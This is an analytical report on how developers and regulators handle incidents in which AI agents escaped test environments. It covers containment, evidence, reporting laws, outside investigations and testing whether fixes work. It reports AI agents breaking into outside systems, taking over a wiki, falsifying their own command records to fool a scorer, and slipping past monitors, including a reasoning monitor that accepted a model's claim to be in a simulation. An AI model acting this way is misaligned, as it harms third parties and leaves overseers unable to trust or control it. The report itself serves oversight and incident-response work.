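Limiting a function can be very effective if the limit covers every route to it. X's restrictions on Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 left a route open through the separate Grok chatbot.

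Returning to an earlier model lets customers keep using the service, but only if the developer has kept that model ready to run and has enough computing capacity to serve them all. The earlier model may also have the same fault, for example if both models learned to cheat from the same training tasks.

Withdrawing the model is the surest option and usually the most disruptive. It caused relatively little disruption for OpenAI on 25 July, when the company stopped running the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had never planned to release that model. But if a hospital used an agent to schedule operations, withdrawing the model overnight could harm patients. The developer might do better to leave the scheduling running and block only the agent's ability to delete or send records.

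Customers can make withdrawal less disruptive by planning for it. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US issued joint guidance for organisations that adopt AI agents. A passage quoted by TinyFish advises them to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the hospital, this could mean keeping staff who can still do the scheduling by hand. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers also get customers' agreement to such corrections beforehand, to avoid contract disputes at the start of an emergency.

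None of these measures reaches copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

### Saving the evidence

Fast containment can destroy the evidence that investigators need. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, and deleting a temporary server also deletes its files. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July, it erased the agents' message board as a side effect. The single-use machines that the agencies recommend cause the same problem, because discarding a machine after each task also discards any records stored only on it.

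Responders can usually avoid most of the loss by isolating a system before they shut it down:

1. Cut the agent's network connections and revoke its credentials, so that it can do no further harm outside.
2. Copy the machine's memory and files.
3. Save the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it read and wrote.
4. Stop the agent.

If the agent could still hurt someone while isolated, for example because it operates machinery, responders should stop it first and accept the loss of evidence.

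Good records matter more for AI agents than for ordinary software. Engineers can often reproduce a software fault by running the program again, but an agent may act differently the second time, even with the same instructions, so the original record may be all that investigators have. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records in July, so a separate system should record the agents' commands and store them where agents cannot change them. Two of the ten practices listed by NIST, NSA and CISA are securing the monitors and collecting, retaining and analysing evidence.

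Investigators then have to turn the records into an account of what happened. According to FRSecure's *The Hugging Face AI Incident Situation*, the attack on Hugging Face produced more than 17,000 events, and the company used AI to help reconstruct the attack because doing so by hand would have taken far longer. This is a sensible use of AI, but the reconstruction should link each claim to the original events so that a person can check a sample of the claims.

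Another company will probably also have some of the evidence. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, while Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done to its servers and had found the name of OpenAI's package server. If the two companies had compared records earlier, they might have identified the source before 20 July.

### Removing the cause, restarting and reviewing

Developers may have to contain an AI incident for much longer than companies contain an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A software company can often release a patch within days, but if the cause lies in a model's training, the developer may need weeks to change the training and produce a new model. Customers can rarely go without a service for that long. A partial restriction that they can tolerate for two months may therefore prevent more harm than a complete shutdown that the developer lifts after two days.

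Responders also have to remove anything the agents left behind, such as the keys that let a different OpenAI model take over the package server again on 19 July. The agencies advise developers to check outside systems as well as their own for such leftovers and for unauthorised communication.

Before agents resume work, developers should "verify and strengthen" containment, in the words of NIST, NSA and CISA. Before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, OpenAI did part of this by blocking the routes its agents had used, but the agents had another way out by the next day. Blocking known routes is a weak basis for a restart if agents are good at finding new ones. OpenAI could have assumed that more flaws existed and restarted the tests on a network with no path to the internet.

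Johnson writes that the agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart, and to decide only after hearing the relevant risks. The second condition is harder to meet. The people who decided on OpenAI's restart did not know about the message board, although some of their colleagues did. Without that information, an executive's approval would have added little. A developer could require everyone who worked on the incident to list what they still cannot explain, and give the executive that list before the restart.

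The review comes last, but it should begin while people still remember what they saw and why they acted as they did. According to Johnson, critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should hire established incident-response firms. Response firms know how to trace an intruder through a network, while METR and Redwood know more about why a model might behave like an intruder, and the Hugging Face case needed both kinds of expertise.

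### How quickly did the companies respond?

It helps to compare responses by when the event occurred, when somebody detected it, when the company responsible told those affected, and when the public heard about it. The victim of the Hugging Face break-in and the company responsible detected it at different times.

| Clock | Break-in at Hugging Face | False tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
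| Occurrence | 8 to 13 July | 18 July |
| Detection | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | 28 September at Anthropic |
| Notification of those affected | 20 July | After 28 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | October |

OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the break-in to discover that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip. In both cases, most of the delay came before the company knew it had anything to report, so better searches of its own records would have saved more time than faster announcements.

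Time to detection is easy to misread because a developer may notice something odd before understanding it. If detection means finding the Hugging Face credentials, OpenAI detected the incident on 20 July, but its monitor had raised an alert about earlier activity in the same test on 27 June. Developers should publish both the date of the first warning and the date they understood it. Otherwise, a company can look quick by counting from the moment it was certain.

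A developer's average detection time can also get worse when its monitoring improves, because the average leaves out incidents that nobody has found. If a company searches its old logs and finds a three-month-old incident, its average rises, even though it now knows more than a company that never looked. Anthropic's 72-day detection time should count against its July monitoring, but its September search deserves credit for finding the incident.

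None of the four clocks measures containment, which matters more to a victim than disclosure does. OpenAI's agents were still active inside the company's own systems on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. A fifth clock that runs until harmful activity ends would include those six days.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the agencies' guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outside reports, but it is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that train and test agents. Hugging Face had to detect the attack and start responding without knowing who was responsible. A victim in that position needs a contact at each major developer who can quickly check whether the activity matches one of the developer's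 own tests.

### If the developer cannot stop its agents

The routine so far assumes that the developer can still switch off its agents. Gruetzemacher considers catastrophic cases in which regaining control is extremely difficult, and divides them into two kinds. In an accidental loss of control, nobody can keep up with the systems, for example because many agents are interacting too quickly. In an adversarial one, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

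For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic interventions that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, like trading halts during a stock market crash. An adversarial system could adapt to a fixed response, so Gruetzemacher proposes increasingly drastic measures against it, starting with closer monitoring and isolation, then shutting down networks and computing infrastructure, and finally cutting power and industrial production. Responders would keep each measure in place until they had confirmed the threat was gone, because lifting it too early could undo their progress.

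Responders may be unable to tell the two kinds apart in the first few hours. OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other and some falsified records, which looks adversarial, but their main aim was to find out how a test scored them. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two kinds can overlap. The best first measures are therefore ones that work in either case, such as cutting off a system's network access and computing power.

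A more serious weakness is that Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, arguing that the response should still work if both are poor. This is plausible for a circuit breaker, since a false alarm would interrupt service for a few hours. It is much harder to accept for a nationwide power cut, which could kill people even if the alarm were false. More harmful measures need stronger evidence, and the framework includes little guidance on how to get it.

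RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and that governments create channels through which developers' employees can safely disclose problems. The events of 2026 support the second recommendation. Unnamed OpenAI employees said they had felt pressure to keep quiet about the agents on the German wiki, though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A protected channel could have brought the information to someone outside the company sooner.

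According to Gruetzemacher, a 2026 paper by Whittlestone and Hobbs from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analyses loss of control through three conditions: misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. A response team could use these to ask whether an agent is pursuing something its developer did not intend, whether people can still correct or stop it, and how much it can do. At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, the agents were well outside their task and had far more access than they needed, but OpenAI could still stop them. Another paper from the centre, by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone, examines gaps in how the UK government handles these risks.

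For most developers, the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the best place to start, because it covers agents they can still switch off. The loss-of-control frameworks also cover decisions that no company can make alone, such as who may order a data centre offline when the agents running there belong to a foreign customer.

### Exercises and published plans

West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that government agencies need realistic exercises because checklists and response plans alone don't expose operational blind spots. In the simplest kind, a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imaginary incident. They may discover that two teams each expected the other to call the victim, but they can't find out this way whether the off switch works.

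In a live drill, an organiser might start a harmless test agent, have it break a rule, and measure how long staff take to notice, stop it and save its records. Staff should also contact an outside organisation during the drill, since messages can go astray, as the email about the false police tip did. Some drills should involve many victims at once. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA warned on 30 November that AI attack tools let intruders attack more organisations, and faster, without changing their methods.

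One successful drill is weak evidence that a plan works. A plan that fails a quarter of the time has a 42% chance of passing three drills in a row, so developers need to repeat drills and vary them. They should also run drills again after major changes, because a new model may act faster than the one staff practised with. The agencies advise using AI systems to attack the controls as well, but only where an agent that went too far could not harm critical systems.

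Planning of this kind is fairly cheap. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Frameworks and playbooks for incident response ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance.

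Even so, few leading developers have published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control, as Guidelight AI Standards, a group that studies frontier safety practices, found in a report described by SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. Some may have private plans. Developers have good reason to keep parts of a plan private, since a detailed description of the controls could help an attacker or end up in the training data of the models it covers. But a developer could safely publish who has authority to order a shutdown, what events trigger one and how long the last drill took, and let independent auditors check the rest.

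## What must be reported, and who investigates?

The public learned about most of the runaway agents of 2026 because a company chose to disclose them or an outsider noticed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies now decide what to report after such events, when and how, and that governments want this to change. California, New York and the EU require some reports by law, but the thresholds are high and none requires an independent investigation.

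### What the laws require

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, China and the EU. California followed that September with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, these developers must report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

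- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

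Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it leaves out behaviour in tests designed to provoke it.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition but shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Fines for failing to report go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined under this clause.

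Under the EU's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, will have to report serious incidents to a national regulator. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU institutions have moved to postpone the main high-risk requirements until at least December 2027. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. The Act's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's.

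A voluntary code of practice adds detail for the largest models. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
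| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National regulator | August 2026 in the original timetable |
| AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
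| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | August 2025 |

Under both state laws, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could have applied.

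The case for applying the deception rule is stronger than the official's answer suggests. Some agents had falsified records of their own commands, and their test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception may not cover it. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the falsification was aimed at an automated scorer, and they found no sign that the agents tampered with records to fool people. It is arguable whether fooling a scorer counts as deceiving the developer. It would be harder to show that the deception materially raised the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

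A California Assembly analysis described the bill's purpose as making sure that "severe or high-risk events are tracked". The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An agency that handles earthquakes and wildfires does not need a report on every stolen password. But a threshold based mainly on injuries is a poor way to prevent repeats, because the first report may arrive only after people have been hurt. New York's faster deadline would not have helped either, since the same definition would probably have kept the 72 hours from starting.

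OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July.

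OpenAI also filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the case met the Act's definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the site was largely dormant. OpenAI may have filed anyway because, under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and because it had just promised to disclose more. The European Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September but did not say when it had received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed promptly.

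Hennis also points out that the code refers to near misses in three places, although the Act never mentions them. For example, a developer may have to reassess its whole safety framework after a near miss. Developers who sign the code therefore have to learn from near misses but do not have to report them.

### The White House's demand

The US has no federal law that requires AI developers to report incidents of this kind. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed visa applications on the department's real website. The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had recently set up, told AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as the task force's first action and a rare attempt by the administration to exert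 more power over AI companies.

The task force called reporting a national security obligation, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Such a statement does not create a legal duty. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to make a rule under its existing powers. The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that stayed silent would not clearly have broken any law, but companies may well comply because the federal government is an important customer and can pressure them in other ways.

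The government's documents are inconsistent about whether companies must report incidents. A week after the demand, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, one of which is notifying the government. Hoefer reports that the task force had just put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, so companies were ordered to report before anyone had decided how they should do it.

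Federal guidance could still become binding through state law. California and New York can both designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for their own reporting rules, if its standards are at least equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the federal version then breaks state law if it doesn't meet those standards. The October guidance might not qualify as written, but a later version with deadlines could.

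### The investigation at OpenAI

A report to a regulator mostly contains what the company already knows and is willing to write down. Learning more requires someone outside the company to look at the evidence. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research do this after the Hugging Face breach, on terms the two sides agreed on 29 July.

The researchers were to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI limited it to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself contributed. OpenAI added the question about the test.

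The terms left out the questions that matter most for preventing a repeat: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. They also excluded the agents' first message board, in May.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, apart from a general description of the terms. It used this power to withhold some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

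Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. A more basic objection is that OpenAI decided whether to allow an investigation. Researchers who hope to be invited back after the next incident have a reason to avoid offending the company, even if they try not to let that influence them.

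The researchers also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own staff. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often summarized events from the point of view of the agent it was describing. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

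The researchers defend the exercise mainly by being open about these limits. They published the terms and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it in the report. To test whether OpenAI had given them a fair sample, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They argue that early access for outsiders is very valuable, and call OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent.

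The investigators' account of the agents' behaviour deserves a good deal of trust, since they had about 1,300 transcripts and could question nine of OpenAI's researchers. Their return visits mattered because OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected itself, and the investigators substantially revised their report after receiving the rest. But the investigation did not cover OpenAI's conduct, so it should not be treated as an independent verdict on the company. California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation and does not need OpenAI's permission to ask about its conduct.

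### How other fields investigate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, has powers that METR and Redwood lacked. It chooses its own questions, can subpoena records and publishes its own conclusions. Aircraft makers and airlines supply technical experts, but the board keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. The board cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Federal law stops people who sue for damages from using the board's reports as evidence, although they can use the underlying facts.

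A board of this kind works best for a small number of severe accidents. For near misses, US aviation has a confidential reporting system, which grew out of a crash that repeated an earlier near miss. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

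The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid the penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

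Wei and Heim found a similar separation in many of the nine industries they studied. Few systems serve both learning and accountability well, because people are less willing to volunteer their mistakes to a system that may punish them. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a weaker attempt to copy the NTSB. The Biden administration set it up in 2022 under an executive order, with members from government and the security industry. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it still publicly blamed a Chinese intrusion into government email on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. Congress had never written the board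 into law, so a new administration could end its work immediately.

In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining these approaches for AI. Developers would have to report certain incidents, anyone could report others voluntarily, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant. The agency would have trouble finding staff, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies it would investigate or own shares in them. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would help keep investigators independent but would shrink the pool of candidates.

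### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach had exposed gaps in the existing rules. Its seven recommendations are to:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses,
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use,
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses,
4. make it easier to establish which agent was responsible,
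5. specify what data developers must preserve,
6. test safe harbours that reward early and candid reports, and
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Mandatory reporting of near misses might have made the biggest difference in July. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline after the alert of 27 June, its report would have been due on 30 June, more than a week before the break-in began. Even if a regulator had not read it in time, whoever wrote it would have had to ask colleagues what they knew about the agents, and some of them had known about the message board since May.

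If agents escape from test environments as often as many researchers suspect, regulators would receive too many reports to study each one. A developer could report immediately when an agent reaches someone else's system or takes over one of the developer's own, and summarise the rest every few months. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the RAISE Act will require the same for New York from January 2027. These summaries could include the less serious cases.

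Better attribution would also have saved time. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July but did not learn whose agents were responsible until the 20th. Developers could attach an identifier to their agents' internet traffic, but an agent using stolen credentials may hide it. Developers' own records would be more dependable, but only if they stored them where agents could not alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records. The rule on preserving data is therefore necessary for good attribution as well as for a good investigation.

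The last recommendation would do the most to prevent repeats at other companies, and current US law is weakest here. On California's form, developers must give little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. California and New York both exempt reports from public records requests. Other developers will see only anonymous totals in an annual report, which California is due to start publishing in 2027 and New York in 2028. They cannot use these totals to check their own models for the same fault, and they may have replaced those models several times before the totals appear. However, New York's office can require more information after an incident, and it could then circulate a description of the cause within weeks.

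### Candour and liability

Hoefer identifies legal liability as the main obstacle to reporting and investigating incidents. A good report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. These facts help other developers prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to prove them.

A company can have a strong financial incentive not to report an incident. Suppose a candid report would add $20 million to its expected legal costs, while an unreported incident has a 10% chance of becoming public. If the incident did become public, the company would face the same $20 million plus New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Staying silent would then cost $2.1 million on average, about a tenth of the cost of reporting.

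There are three ways to change this result:

- A much larger fine would work, but it would have to reach $180 million. The EU can fine developers of the largest models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, which would be enough for any company with a turnover above $6 billion.
- A higher chance of discovery reduces the fine needed. If protection for whistleblowers raised that chance to 50%, a fine of $20 million would do.
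- A safe harbour reduces the cost of reporting. If it removed 90% of the added legal costs, reporting would cost $2 million, slightly less than silence.

Real companies also care about their reputations, and concealment usually looks worse than the original failure, so they will often report even when this calculation implies they shouldn't. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications before any law or order required it to.

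The objection to safe harbours is that they can protect negligence. In the example, a careless company saves $18 million by reporting, and the people it harmed may find it harder to win compensation. The company also has less reason to prevent the incident. A reasonable compromise, based on the aviation rules, would be to protect the report itself and waive fines for a first, unintentional failure, while leaving victims free to sue using other evidence. The safe harbour should not cover concealment or a second failure with the same cause. Developers would then have strong reasons both to report early and to fix the fault before it recurred.

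The White House has moved towards safe harbours, but without most of these limits. The Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force also advised federal agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page. Officials reportedly worried that threats of regulatory action, which the task force itself had made a month earlier, were discouraging companies from sharing information.

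This advice would offer limited protection even if every agency followed it, because it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A company deciding whether to report has to consider both. The state laws make this worse by using the same reports for learning and punishment. New York's office must consider passing each report to the attorney general, who can sue the company. Companies would probably report more honestly if they sent detailed accounts of causes to a separate body with no power to punish, as pilots do with NASA.

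### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to admit outside assessors before anything has gone wrong. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

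These arrangements fix some of the problems with the July investigation. Assessors who already know a company's systems do not have to spend their first two days learning them, and may hear about an incident that management would rather not report. An assessor at OpenAI might have told its leaders about the message board that some staff had seen in May.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to hand over records and change its practices, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR's staff have no such authority, and their access depends on an agreement with the company they assess. Small organisations such as METR must also divide their staff between several companies. A law could keep the useful part of the arrangement by guaranteeing access and letting an outside body decide disputes over redactions.

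### Open models and small operators

Embedded assessors can watch only companies that let them in, and the reporting laws have a similar gap. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law uses the wrong measure by defining a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. An agent's danger also depends on how much it can do without supervision, what tools it has and where it runs. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which openly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices.

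Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model, builds an agent with it, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network. The small company did not train the model, so neither state law requires it to report. The original developer may have to report if the model is large enough and the harm severe enough, but it probably does not know about the incident. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will cover some of these cases, because they depend on what a system does, regardless of the model's size.

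Matias and Zhang recommend collecting reports from everyone involved in supplying and running an AI system. Wei and Heim describe how farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all report on pesticides, because the manufacturer rarely sees the harm. Cloud providers and security firms could do the same for AI agents. Aviation offers some evidence that extra sources are worth having. A study Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's database. Most reports come from one main system, but at least ten others also contribute.

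Small operators are unlikely to hire lawyers to decide whether an event qualifies, so a duty to report would need a short form and a simple test, such as whether an agent entered a system without its owner's permission. Before such a duty exists, victims could report some incidents themselves. California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and New York's will do the same from January 2027. However, neither law requires the state to review reports from anyone but developers, so a complaint from the moderator of a small German wiki could go unread.

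## How can anyone tell whether a fix has worked?

Early results can mislead a regulator about whether a developer's fix has worked. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI's newly rebuilt package server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 35 hours later, agents used a different flaw to get through the server to the public internet. The three blocked attempts were some evidence that OpenAI had closed the old routes, but they were almost no evidence that the server was secure.

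### What the developers changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both published lists of corrective actions in August. The table groups the main ones by what they do, starting with those that give the best grounds for restarting a suspended activity.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the damage | Separate virtual machines for high-risk agents, behind two independent network barriers; rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart | Stronger isolation for the riskiest hacking tests; later, no live web access in internal evaluations |
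| Detect the behaviour | Monitoring of capable agents' written reasoning during training and evaluations, with alerts to staff day and night | Real-time monitoring that blocks an agent's attempts to escape |
| Prevent the behaviour | Training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is broken | Repairing training tasks that reward cheating; more alignment training |

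Isolation comes first because a developer can test it directly and it works whatever the agent is trying to do. But it protects only the activities it covers. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing old transcripts for unauthorised internet access. In August, a model in a different kind of test still had live web access and filed more visa applications on a real government site. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

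Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the alert in time. OpenAI now expects staff to respond to its most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff let the hacking test continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a faster mechanism that blocks the agent's action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and the company widened it.

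Training comes last only because its success is hard to verify. It may matter most in the long run, because developers cannot isolate agents that need the internet. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April. It found faults in over 10% of the tasks, including some that rewarded cheating, and used those again only after fixing them. But some reviewers dismissed warnings about other flawed tasks as false alarms, and the company thinks such lapses may have contributed to the summer's incidents.

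In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks that it had found in its own training. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Flawed tasks can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, so repairing them is worthwhile, but the experiment can't establish how much they contributed to any particular incident.

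### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer repairs an agent and then runs it *n* times without failure. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

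After 3,000 clean runs, the agent could therefore still fail as often as once in 1,000 runs, or up to 1,000 times in a million. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests alone cannot rule out the higher one. The exact formula is better for very small samples. For three refusals, like those of OpenAI's rebuilt server, it gives an upper bound of 63%, so nearly two in three attempts might still succeed.

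Serious failures can be much rarer than one in 1,000. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs has a 12% chance of including at least one break-in. A developer would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. These figures are rough because the rate combines several models and tests.

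A developer that plans a million runs needs three million test runs without a failure to be 95% confident that it should expect no more than one failure. The number of test runs required rises as use grows. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so even at the shorter length, three million runs would take 30 million hours of agent activity. Shorter tests would use less compute but could miss the problem. OpenAI found that its agents became more likely to probe their test environment and join the message board the longer they worked.

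Combining barriers makes it easier to tell whether a fix has worked. Suppose 3,000 runs without an escape attempt show that an agent tries to escape at most once in 1,000 runs, and 3,000 failed attacks on its test environment show that at most one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If the two risks are independent, the agent escapes at most about once in a million runs.

Barriers may fail together. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5, a model that some partners can use without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads agents' reasoning after the event, and found that it would not have caught the attack, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. The same bad reasoning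 that accompanied the attack also hid it from the monitor, so multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's, as if the two were independent, would have made the system look much safer than it was.

### Why the last incident is a poor test for the next

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that future runs resemble the tests. A developer can run a repaired agent on the package server 3,000 times without learning whether the agent would leave messages on a public wiki.

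Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. It has since added one. The test is useful because later models may fail in the same way, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain. OpenAI likewise warns that future incidents may not resemble the break-in at Hugging Face.

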